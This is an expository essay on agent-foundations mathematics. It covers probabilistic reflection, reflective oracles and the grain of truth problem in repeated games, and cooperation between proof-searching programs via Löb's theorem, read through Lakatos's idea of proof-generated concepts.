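In the draft's proof, each x is a coherent assignment Q that gives T probability 1. An acceptable reply to Q is an assignment of the same kind that describes Q correctly, meaning that whenever a < Q(φ) < b, it gives probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b". An assignment that is an acceptable reply to itself satisfies the reflection principle.

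Most of the conditions are easy to check. Every Q has a reply, because T has no axioms about the symbol P, so the symbol can stand for Q. A mixture of two replies is also a reply, because if both give a sentence probability 1, so does the mixture. The closed graph condition takes more care to check, and it depends on the intervals being open.

If Q(G) is below 1/2, every acceptable reply gives G probability 1, and if Q(G) is above 1/2, every acceptable reply gives it 0. The graph of the reply's probability for G against Q(G) therefore runs along the top of the unit square up to 1/2 and along the bottom after that. If replies also had to get exact values right, a reply to a Q with Q(G) = 1/2 would have to give probability 1 to "P(G) = 1/2", and therefore probability 0 to G. The graph would then jump from the top to the bottom without meeting the diagonal.

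With open intervals, a reply to this Q may give G any probability from 0 to 1. The graph now has a vertical line at 1/2 that joins the top to the bottom. This line crosses the diagonal at 1/2, the same value derived earlier in the argument about G.

The general argument is similar. Suppose that Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q and that their replies approach R. If Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Qₙ(φ) for every large enough n, because Q(φ) is some distance from both endpoints. The replies to those Qₙ therefore give "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1, and so does their limit R. The argument fails for closed intervals. If the values Qₙ(φ) are 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on, they approach 1/2, but none of them lies between 1/2 and 0.6 inclusive, so neither their replies nor the limit of those replies need give "1/2 ≤ P(φ) ≤ 0.6" probability 1.

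### Did the concept come from the proof?

Lakatos's standard example was uniform convergence, which Seidel found by asking what Cauchy's argument required. Inexact knowledge of oneself looks like a similar case. Few people setting out to define accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs would think to distinguish open from closed intervals, but applying Kakutani's theorem requires exactly that distinction.

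The history partly supports this. Yudkowsky reports that Christiano came to a week-long workshop with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem to get consistent probabilistic reflection. The group spent the week proving that successive versions either couldn't work or wouldn't help a self-modifying agent. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that seemed like it might work. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) also credits the idea to Christiano and its development to a series of workshops. So the group started with a method of proof and adjusted the principle until the method worked.

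But the idea of giving a theory a probability symbol was also there from the start, so the proof could have supplied at most the exact form of the principle. One can reach even that form without Kakutani's theorem, since the sentence G refutes the version with closed intervals in two lines. If P(G) = 1/2, then "1/2 ≤ P(G) ≤ 0.6" must have probability 1, so P(G) = 0. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one of the draft's authors says the group had tried closed intervals "a fair bit" without luck, which sounds more like trial and error than reading a condition off a proof. Nobody recorded which failed version led to the open intervals.

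One author also had an independent reason to accept the inexactness. He remarks in the same discussion that he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when writing code.

On balance, the form of the principle is a proof-generated concept, though less clearly so than uniform convergence. A counterexample like G shows that exact self-knowledge is impossible, but not how much of it must be given up. One might have had to accept an error of 1%, or give up on large classes of sentences. The fixed-point argument shows that giving up the boundaries is enough. Reflective oracles are similar in that they may answer borderline questions at random. The 2008 theory, which was meant to include a truth predicate, gave up countable additivity instead, so what must be given up depends on what one is trying to express and on how one proves it possible.

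Readers of the draft also supplied smaller examples of a proof improving its theorem. One pointed out that the main theorem was trivial as printed, because it applied the principle only to sentences without the symbol P, and an assignment of only 0s and 1s would satisfy it. An author replied that a prime mark was missing, and that the proof established the stronger claim about the whole extended language. Readers of the walkthrough then couldn't derive from the three printed coherence rules that "φ and ψ" has the same probability as "ψ and φ", although the draft's argument requires equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities. They proposed adding this requirement or changing the first rule. They had found this hidden lemma by trying to fill in the steps, without anyone having produced a counterexample to it. This suggests that in formal work the method depends less on someone happening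 to find a counterexample than it did with polyhedra.

### An assignment that no program can compute

An agent would need to calculate these probabilities, but no program can. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post notes that no program can even assign a probability above 1/2 to every sentence that Peano arithmetic proves and below 1/2 to every sentence it refutes. Such a program would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which a diagonal argument shows no program can do.

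*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat and the post's author, defines a probability assignment that is as close to computable as one can reasonably expect. A program could compute it if it had access to a device that decides whether any given program stops. An ordinary program can only keep revising its estimates, which eventually settle, but there is no general way to determine when they have. The assignment also satisfies the reflection principle for its own definition, where the original needed a special symbol.

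The procedure first searches for a proof in T that the assignment does not behave in some particular way on some finite list of sentences. If it finds one, it makes the assignment behave in exactly that way, so T has proved something false. If T is sound, no such proof exists, and the procedure goes on to compute a fixed point. As a result, T can prove almost nothing specific about the assignment, which would be awkward for an agent that wanted to reason about its own probabilities. A commenter considers this less of a problem because an agent could learn about its probabilities by observing them.

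### Trust in oneself and in successors

Yudkowsky's announcement warned that the result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* later identified a more basic problem: no coherent assignment that satisfies the reflection principle can give positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle stated in its own language.

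The sentence S shows why, at least for the full principle. The argument that P(S) = 1 used only coherence and the reflection principle, so one can repeat it inside the extended language to show that if P is coherent and reflective, then P(S) = 1, which means that S is false. But the assignment gives S probability 1, so it must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and reflective, even though the claim is true.

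Each instance of the principle still has probability 1, so this is the same gap between the instances and the general claim that Weaver found for proofs. The gap matters for an agent choosing a successor because the agent cannot check the successor's beliefs one at a time. Gathering evidence doesn't close the gap either, since updating never raises a probability from 0. The researchers who proved the impossibility result had hoped that an agent could gain trust in itself by repeated updating, but they concluded that it could not.

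The principle also does little to prevent bad decisions. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post describes an agent choosing between option A, which pays 10 if a certain sentence is false and nothing if it is true, and option B, which always pays 5. The sentence is equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is below 0.1", so its probability is 0.1 and A is worth 9 on average. Yet there seems to be a coherent probability assignment that satisfies the principle and on which the agent takes B. The agent is practically certain that it won't choose A, and *given* that it does choose A, it considers the sentence more likely true than not. A therefore looks worth less than 5, which justifies the agent's near-certainty that it won't choose A. Another commenter, who had seen similar cases, explains that the reflection principle need not hold conditional on an action the agent won't take.

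A weaker principle requires only that the assignment's average estimate of P(φ) be right, not that the assignment pin P(φ) down to every interval around its real value. There is a proof, which nobody had independently checked when it was posted, that an assignment can satisfy a principle of this kind and also give probability 1 to the claim that it does. In the discussion of the limit-computable assignment, a commenter calls a version of this a promising basis for self-trust. But the weaker principle allows much larger errors. If P(φ) is really 0.5, the assignment may give equal probability to "P(φ) = 0.2" and "P(φ) = 0.8" and none to the correct value.

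## Reflective oracles and the grain of truth problem

Two players who reason about each other face much the same circularity as an agent that reasons about its own beliefs. Each player's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects. Game theorists usually avoid this circularity by assuming a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. But this assumption doesn't explain how players who start out ignorant of one another would reach one.

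In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied games that the same players repeat forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to them. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, everyone eventually predicts the game accurately, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. In a discussion paper on the two-player case, Kalai and Lehrer put the condition more simply. Each player's beliefs must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning they give positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy.

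A prior probability of one in a billion is enough, because evidence will raise it if the strategy keeps predicting better than its rivals, whereas updating never raises a probability of zero.

The condition is stronger than it looks because each player plays a best response to their beliefs, so those beliefs must cover best responses to beliefs of the same kind. The grain of truth problem is to find a rich class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs spread over that same class.

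### A small class that works

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

One class of strategies for the repeated game is the "grim trigger" strategies. The strategy gₜ cooperates until round t and defects from then on, but if the opponent defects earlier, it starts defecting at once and never stops. The class also includes a strategy that never defects first.

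Suppose a player believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies but doesn't know which. Once either of them has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the best response is to do the same. Before that, the player only has to decide when to defect first, and any choice of round gives one of the gₜ. The class therefore contains a best response to any beliefs over it.

However, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that adding tit-for-tat breaks the class. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who suspects that the opponent is using it may want to cooperate again after a run of mutual defections, to see if the opponent follows, but no strategy in the enlarged class does that.

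Much larger classes fail for other reasons. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but there are uncountably many strategies, so no set of beliefs can give each one a positive probability. The class of computable strategies is countable, but it generally lacks the best responses. In matching pennies, for example, each player chooses heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. If the first player's predictions came from a program, the second player could run that program and always choose the side it rated less likely. The first player would never learn to predict this strategy, even though it is computable.

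At the other extreme, any Nash equilibrium solves the problem with one strategy per player. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues call this solution trivial because it leaves the players nothing to learn.

### Two impossibility results

Nachbar (1996) warned that predicting an opponent may conflict with playing well against one. As Wyeth and colleagues state his result, no class of strategies can satisfy four particular conditions at once. The result applies to repeated games like matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player who must commit first does worse.

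- *Learnability*: each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- *Caution and symmetry*: the class still contains a strategy after a simple modification, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- *Purity*: for every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one in the class that only makes moves to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed positive probability.
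- *Consistency*: each player always has a response in the class that is very nearly the best.

In matching pennies, the conflict arises roughly as follows. The first player's strategy may randomise. By purity, the class contains a deterministic strategy D such that the first player makes D's move with at least some fixed probability in every round. By symmetry, the class also contains a strategy for the second player that always chooses the opposite of D's move. The first player learns to predict this opponent and should then match it almost every time. But D's move always loses to this opponent, and the first player still makes it with at least that fixed probability in every round. So the first player's strategy isn't close to a best response.

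Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. In Wyeth and colleagues' account, Foster and Young add a small random amount to the payoffs of a game like matching pennies. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same, and after the random change the probability of an exact tie is zero, so neither player randomises. If both could also predict each other, each would exploit the other's next move, which is impossible when only one of them can win. Foster and Young describe a feedback loop in which one player's prediction changes the opponent's behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong. They concluded that in some situations perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict one another from their actions alone.

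### A device that may answer at random

Reflective oracles, which eventually helped with the grain of truth problem, came from work on a different question. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano objected that game theory treats players as special because the description of a game has to list them, even though real players are physical objects like rocks and clouds. They wanted an agent that could treat its opponent as an ordinary part of its environment.

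Suppose both players in matching pennies are programs, and each has the other's code. If each runs the other to predict its move, neither ever finishes. Unlimited computing power doesn't help. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that decides whether any ordinary program stops, wouldn't help either, because a program with one cannot in general predict another program that also has one.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device of another kind. A query to it consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p. The program may flip coins, and it may query the same oracle. If T is certain to stop and output either 0 or 1, the rules are:

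- if T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes;
- if that probability is less than p, the oracle answers no;
- if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, and may choose at random.

A program can be designed to contradict the oracle. It queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. As with the liar sentence in probabilistic logic, every value of q except 1/2 leads to a contradiction. For example, if q were below 1/2, the program would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, and q would be 1.

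So q = 1/2. The oracle has to answer yes with probability 1/2, and the program outputs 0 and 1 equally often. The rules leave borderline queries open, but here the program's design fixes the probability of a yes. If the program asked about 0.7 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning would give 1 − q = 0.7, and the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.3.

The undecided boundary serves the same purpose as in the probabilistic reflection principle. Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalised form of Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist.

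A program may also run forever for some outcomes of its coin flips, in which case the probabilities of its outputs add up to less than 1. The oracle can then divide the missing probability among the outputs in any consistent way. In effect, it turns every program, including those that never stop, into a proper probability distribution.

### Matching pennies with a shared oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected payoffs. The agent writes down a program that outputs 1 with probability

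(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2, which is the case exactly when action 1 is better. The agent takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 otherwise. If the actions are equally good, the query is borderline, and the oracle's answer may be random, which does no harm because either action will do.

Suppose two such agents play matching pennies using the same oracle, with heads as action 1. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second player choose heads. The first player wins with probability b by choosing heads and 1 − b by choosing tails, so the formula gives b. For the second player, who wins on a mismatch, it gives 1 − a.

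If b were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so a would be 1. But then 1 − a would be 0, so the second player would always choose tails and b would be 0. If b were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make b equal to 1. So b must be 1/2, and a must be too, since otherwise the second player would always choose the same side. These are the probabilities in the game's only Nash equilibrium, although neither agent's code includes a coin flip.

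Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents in any such game play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of the game there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. Conversely, for a finite set of queries that meets certain conditions, they construct a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers.

"Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Classical Game Theory" shows that game theory need not treat players as special objects, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why people would play an equilibrium. A reflective oracle's answers must be consistent with each other by definition, so agents who share one already have the matching expectations that such an explanation would have to account for. The grain of truth problem is harder because the players must learn.

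### The 2016 solution and its repair

Leike and colleagues applied reflective oracles to learning. Their class consists of everything that can be computed by a program that can flip coins and query one fixed reflective oracle. It includes all ordinary computable strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and much else.

Best responses stay inside the class because of how the oracle handles ties. A program can estimate the values of two actions to any precision, so if they differ, it will eventually determine which is larger. If they are equal, it could go on comparing them forever. An agent with the oracle asks one question and acts on the answer, and in a tie either action is optimal. A deterministic best response also always exists, but it is typically outside the class.

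Leike and colleagues also showed that an ordinary program can approximate some reflective oracles. Their procedure goes through all possible queries in a fixed order. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k queries a probability that the oracle answers yes, chosen from the multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks that the results don't contradict the assigned probabilities. If no extension of the earlier probabilities passes the check, the procedure backs up and changes them. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every probability eventually settles, as the estimates did for the limit-computable probability assignment.

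They then claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" convergence for Bayesian players who know the repeated game they are playing. Such players update their beliefs and play best responses to them. The detailed results were for players who must also learn what the game is, and the proofs for several players were left to Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

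A grain of truth isn't enough for Bayesian players in an unknown game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The second player wins a third of the rounds, and could win all of them by repeating tails, tails, heads. But the second player initially believes that any departure from heads would very likely mean getting nothing ever again. It prefers winning a third of the time to taking that risk, so it never experiments and never learns that this belief is false.

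Thompson sampling avoids this. A player who uses it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The player therefore tries actions that a cautious best response would avoid. Leike and colleagues show that if all players use Thompson sampling, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1.

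Eight years later, Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, concluded that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It had neither constructed the class of *strategies* that the theorem requires nor proved that the theorem's conditions hold. It had also wrongly claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

The missing step is to show that the player's beliefs stay in the class. A player who is unsure which strategy the opponent uses will expect a weighted mixture of them, which is itself a strategy. If this mixture is in the class, so is the player's best response. Keeping the mixture in the class is straightforward when the weights add up to 1, but the usual weights in this field, which favour short programs, add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. To predict the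 next move, the player has to divide the probability of the moves so far and the next one together by the probability of the moves so far. If a program can only approximate both numbers from below, the quotient may rise or fall as the estimates improve, so the program can't approximate it from below.

Wyeth and colleagues get round this with a program that asks the oracle about itself. It approximates the top of the fraction from below, as before, and for the bottom it uses its own probability for the moves so far, as completed by the oracle. The resulting strategy, ζ, is in the class. For every strategy π in the class there is a positive weight w such that, for any sequence of moves,

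ζ(moves) ≥ w × π(moves).

Whichever strategy the opponent uses, ζ never underestimates the probability of a sequence by more than a fixed factor, so a player with these beliefs can learn to predict the opponent.

Given ζ, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. If all players start with these beliefs and play best responses in a known, computable, infinitely repeated game, their play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care very little about later rounds eventually choose heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise.

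This is a good example of a hidden lemma, since it is easy to assume, without noticing, that the beliefs belong to the class too. Nobody produced a game in which the 2016 claim failed. People found the gap when they tried to fill in the steps by stating Kalai and Lehrer's conditions exactly and proving them, much as filling in the steps exposed the gap in the coherence rules for probabilistic logic.

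### Which assumption failed?

The new class violates purity, so it doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem. It meets his other three conditions. Wyeth and colleagues show the violation with another diagonal argument. The programs can be listed as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. In round t, a new strategy queries the oracle on whether Tₜ is more likely to play heads than tails, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some Tₜ, and in round t the new strategy is certain to make the opposite move. So no deterministic strategy in the class plays only moves that the new strategy might make.

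One of Wyeth and colleagues' two replies to Foster and Young is that the class is countable, so nobody can change the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. This is exception-barring. A real number drawn at random is almost never computable, so the reply excludes nearly all the games Foster and Young's result covers and does not dispute their argument.

Their other reply is better because it identifies the step in Foster and Young's argument that fails. A player's beliefs include programs that sometimes run forever, and the oracle assigns the missing probability. It can therefore shift those beliefs enough to make heads and tails worth exactly the same. If heads pays slightly more than tails, the oracle can adjust the player's expectations to compensate. Foster and Young's argument requires exact ties to disappear when the payoffs change, but here they can persist. Wyeth and colleagues give this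 as an explanation, though, not as a theorem about randomly changed payoffs.

The grim triggers were also exception-barring, of the kind that Lakatos called strategic withdrawal. Their class is safe but too small to include even tit-for-tat. The reflective-oracle class is closer to lemma-incorporation. It keeps every computable strategy, and people can now identify purity as the assumption in Nachbar's theorem that the earlier pessimism depended on. Purity matters because a randomising strategy in the new class often can't be replaced with a deterministic one.

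But the history doesn't follow Lakatos's pattern. Fallenstein and colleagues don't cite Nachbar, and they defined reflective oracles for games with a single round. They were trying to make self-reference consistent, and the violation of purity was a by-product. The explanation of how it helps with the grain of truth problem came later. On Hallett's view of mathematical progress, this counts in favour of reflective oracles, because they helped to solve a problem they weren't designed for. By Wyeth and colleagues' count, that problem had been open for 22 years before anyone found a non-trivial class that solved it.

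### Why would the players share an oracle?

All these results require every player to use the *same* reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify.

The difficulty is clearest in a game with several equilibria. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle leads both drivers to keep left, and another leads both to keep right. Drivers who share either oracle pass safely even if they have never met, but drivers with different oracles can both reason perfectly and still crash. Assuming a shared oracle therefore assumes much of the coordination that game theorists would like to explain. In a repeated game, drivers with different oracles might learn from the first crash, but the guarantee no longer applies, because a strategy computed with one driver's oracle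 may not be in the class that the other considers possible.

The approximation procedure might help a little, because two players who ran it with the same order of queries and the same rule for choosing among options would settle on the same oracle. But they would have to agree on the order and the rule, which is a weaker assumption of the same kind. Wyeth and colleagues speculate that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model for people in a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind.

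They also leave open whether reflective oracles are central to the problem or just one of many solutions. Reflective oracles differ widely. Only some can be approximated by a program, and for any probability distribution over sequences there is a reflective oracle that makes it computable. The ordinary computable distributions are available with every reflective oracle, but nobody knows whether any others are. If very different devices would work equally well, the grain of truth is the important concept and the oracle is one way to obtain it.

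### Agents that predict themselves

The assumption is easiest to defend when the "players" are one agent at different times. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, chooses actions by planning through every possible future. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts its own later actions and takes the action that looks best given that prediction.

Such an agent needs a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its own strategy must be among those it considers possible. The 2023 argument relied on this without constructing a class of strategies for which it holds. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it holds for the reflective-oracle class, which closes one gap in the argument that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI. The argument also needs a technical condition on how the agent would behave in situations it doesn't reach, and nobody has shown that this condition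 holds for any class.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to agents with beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves. The paper uses reflective oracles to build a class that contains every computable universe and in which the agents have a grain of truth. Because an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, its choice can be evidence about what similar agents will choose. The prior makes this more likely because it favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

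This changes which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier, and believes with probability p that its opponent will make the same choice. If it takes its own choice as evidence of its opponent's, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p from defecting. Cooperating looks better whenever p is above 5/7, and p is 1 for an exact copy. In the Nash equilibrium, both players defect.

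Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. They prove that their agents converge to approximate equilibria of this kind if the agents have a grain of truth.

A grain of truth alone doesn't lead to Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also requires each player to hold independent beliefs about the others, which rules out treating one's own choice as evidence about theirs. Similarly, the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues judge an action only by what it would cause. A defender of that approach would say that an agent facing its copy has no control over the copy's choice, and that defecting earns the agent 2 more if the copy cooperates and 1 more if the copy defects. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent that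 ignores its similarity to the copy leaves out something it knows about the world.

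## Cooperation between programs by Löb's theorem

An agent that faces its copy has to judge how alike the two of them are. Programs can judge this better if they can read each other's code. Suppose two people each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each program receives the other's source code, then cooperates or defects. The payoffs are the same as before, so defecting still earns more against any fixed move. But each program's move now depends on the other's code, so submitting a program that defects may cause the other to defect too.

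R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both people submit this program, they get 3 each, and either one would get at most 1 by switching to another program. Such a pair is a *program equilibrium*, which means that neither person could do better by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004.

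This kind of cooperation is fragile, since one extra space in the code ends it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. They wanted a program that could work out which opponents to cooperate with.

### Two programs that look for proofs

The simplest candidate, FairBot, cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

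Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev had shown in an unpublished draft. This is less obvious, because it also looks consistent for both to find no proof and defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a short argument for two identical copies in an appendix. If there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, FairBot finds it and cooperates. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

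The longer version doesn't require the programs to have the same code. Let F and G be two FairBots by different programmers. Let A be "F cooperates with G" and B be "G cooperates with F". Peano arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A, from the rules that G and F follow.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both claims yields a proof of each.
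4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. F and G can search for proofs in different theories, as long as both include a common theory in which the argument works.

The same theorem was an obstacle for the reservoir program, because that program needed □φ → φ for every action its successor might take. F and G need the implication for only one sentence, and their rules make it true, since they cooperate when they find a proof of cooperation.

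The theorem leads to whatever action the programs take when they find a proof, which need not be cooperation. Two programs that defect if they can prove the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect by the same argument.

### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious fault. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. Technically, this person is in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

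Their second program, PrudentBot, therefore cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- Peano arithmetic *plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent* proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition. The table gives the payoff to the program on the left.

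| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The extra axiom is needed to prove that PrudentBot cooperates with itself. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent theory would prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so Peano arithmetic would be proving its own consistency. Adding the axiom makes the proof possible. This is a small example of what Lakatos described, since someone would find the condition by asking what the proof requires.

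The reference to a third program is also necessary. Barasz and colleagues consider programs whose moves depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour. If such a program considers only the opponent's move against it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. It can't tell the two opponents apart, because both provably cooperate with it.

But no program is best against every opponent. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues found several such obstacles and left open whether any useful definition of an optimal program exists.

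### Proofs of limited length

No one could run FairBot as described, because it can defect only after checking infinitely many possible proofs and finding none that works. A realistic version would search only proofs of up to k symbols. It might seem that two such programs, F and G, must defect, because F would need a proof that G finds a proof that F finds a proof, and so on, which wouldn't fit in k symbols.

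Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, showed otherwise. Let φ(k) be a claim about the number k, and suppose that the theory proves, for all k above some threshold,

if φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ(k).

Then for every large enough k, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. If φ(k) is the claim that the bounded FairBot cooperates with its copy, the supposition holds by the program's design, so for large k both copies cooperate. The proof stays within k symbols because it reasons about the searches in general instead of retracing them. It has to include the number k, which takes only about as many symbols as k has digits. Critch's blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* concludes that unlimited computing power was not the source of the strange behaviour.

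Critch assumed that a theory can confirm one of its own proofs in a number of steps proportional to the proof's length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption with a weaker bound, which they prove for a specific version of Peano arithmetic. They checked the whole argument in the proof assistant Lean, and language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code.

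Their work also exposed an error. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell discussed a program that defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, as one would expect, since CooperateBot never defects. But suppose there is a short proof that the program defects. Then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" follows, because its first half is false, and so the program defects. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, for large k the program therefore defects against everyone, including CooperateBot, which even people who knew the theorem very well had missed.

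PrudentBot is harder to bound than FairBot. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems would hold for bounded programs "with the right parameters". In the version that Duclaux and colleagues study, both of PrudentBot's searches have the same limit k, and it isn't known whether this program cooperates with itself. To do so, it would need a proof of at most k symbols that another search of length k fails. Whether such a proof exists depends on an open problem about how long a proof a theory needs to show that it has no proof of a contradiction within a given length. A larger limit for the second search might well restore cooperation, as the stronger theory did in the unbounded case. But the step from unlimited to limited search relied on a hidden lemma, that a search's failure can be proved within the same limit as the search itself.

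### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run its opponent to see what it does. Barasz and colleagues set this idea aside because two such programs would simulate each other forever. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld published a program that avoids the problem. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the result.

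When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but with ε = 0.1 the chain ends after ten runs on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies the move of the program it simulated, so both players always cooperate. A player who submits DefectBot instead gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4, compared with 3 for cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) treats programs of this type as simulating a repeated game, in which copying the last move is tit-for-tat.

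The method has two drawbacks that FairBot avoids. DefectBot exploits the program with probability ε. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This is more than one for small ε, so the number of simulations can grow without limit.

Oesterheld's simulating program and FairBot can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) addresses this question. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program is certain to cooperate too. So if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot finds it and cooperates, and the simulating program does too. It then follows from Löb's theorem that such a proof exists.

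Programs with different code can therefore cooperate robustly without Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues claimed only that the theorem *enables* such cooperation, which remains true, but they passed over simulation on the assumption that a program must simulate its opponent every time. The theorem is still needed to explain why programs that search for proofs cooperate, and these programs have a guarantee against exploitation that Oesterheld's program lacks. Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof two sides of the same coin, since a completed simulation proves what a program does. That seems too simple for two FairBots, which cooperate because of a proof that neither could get by running the other to the end.

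### Which came first?

Slepnev's forum post *AI cooperation in practice* was already on a reading list of 9 October 2010, about two years before the workshop that refined the results on the Löbian obstacle. The dates therefore don't support the idea that researchers first met Löb's theorem as an obstacle and later found a use for it. On the forum's wiki, the proofs by Slepnev (user name Cousin it) begin with a program that searches proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that the program itself returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. He argued that it does return 1. Slepnev warned in the post that the proof was "probably wrong or incomplete", but it already had a limited search and a claim that comes true because the program finds a proof of it.

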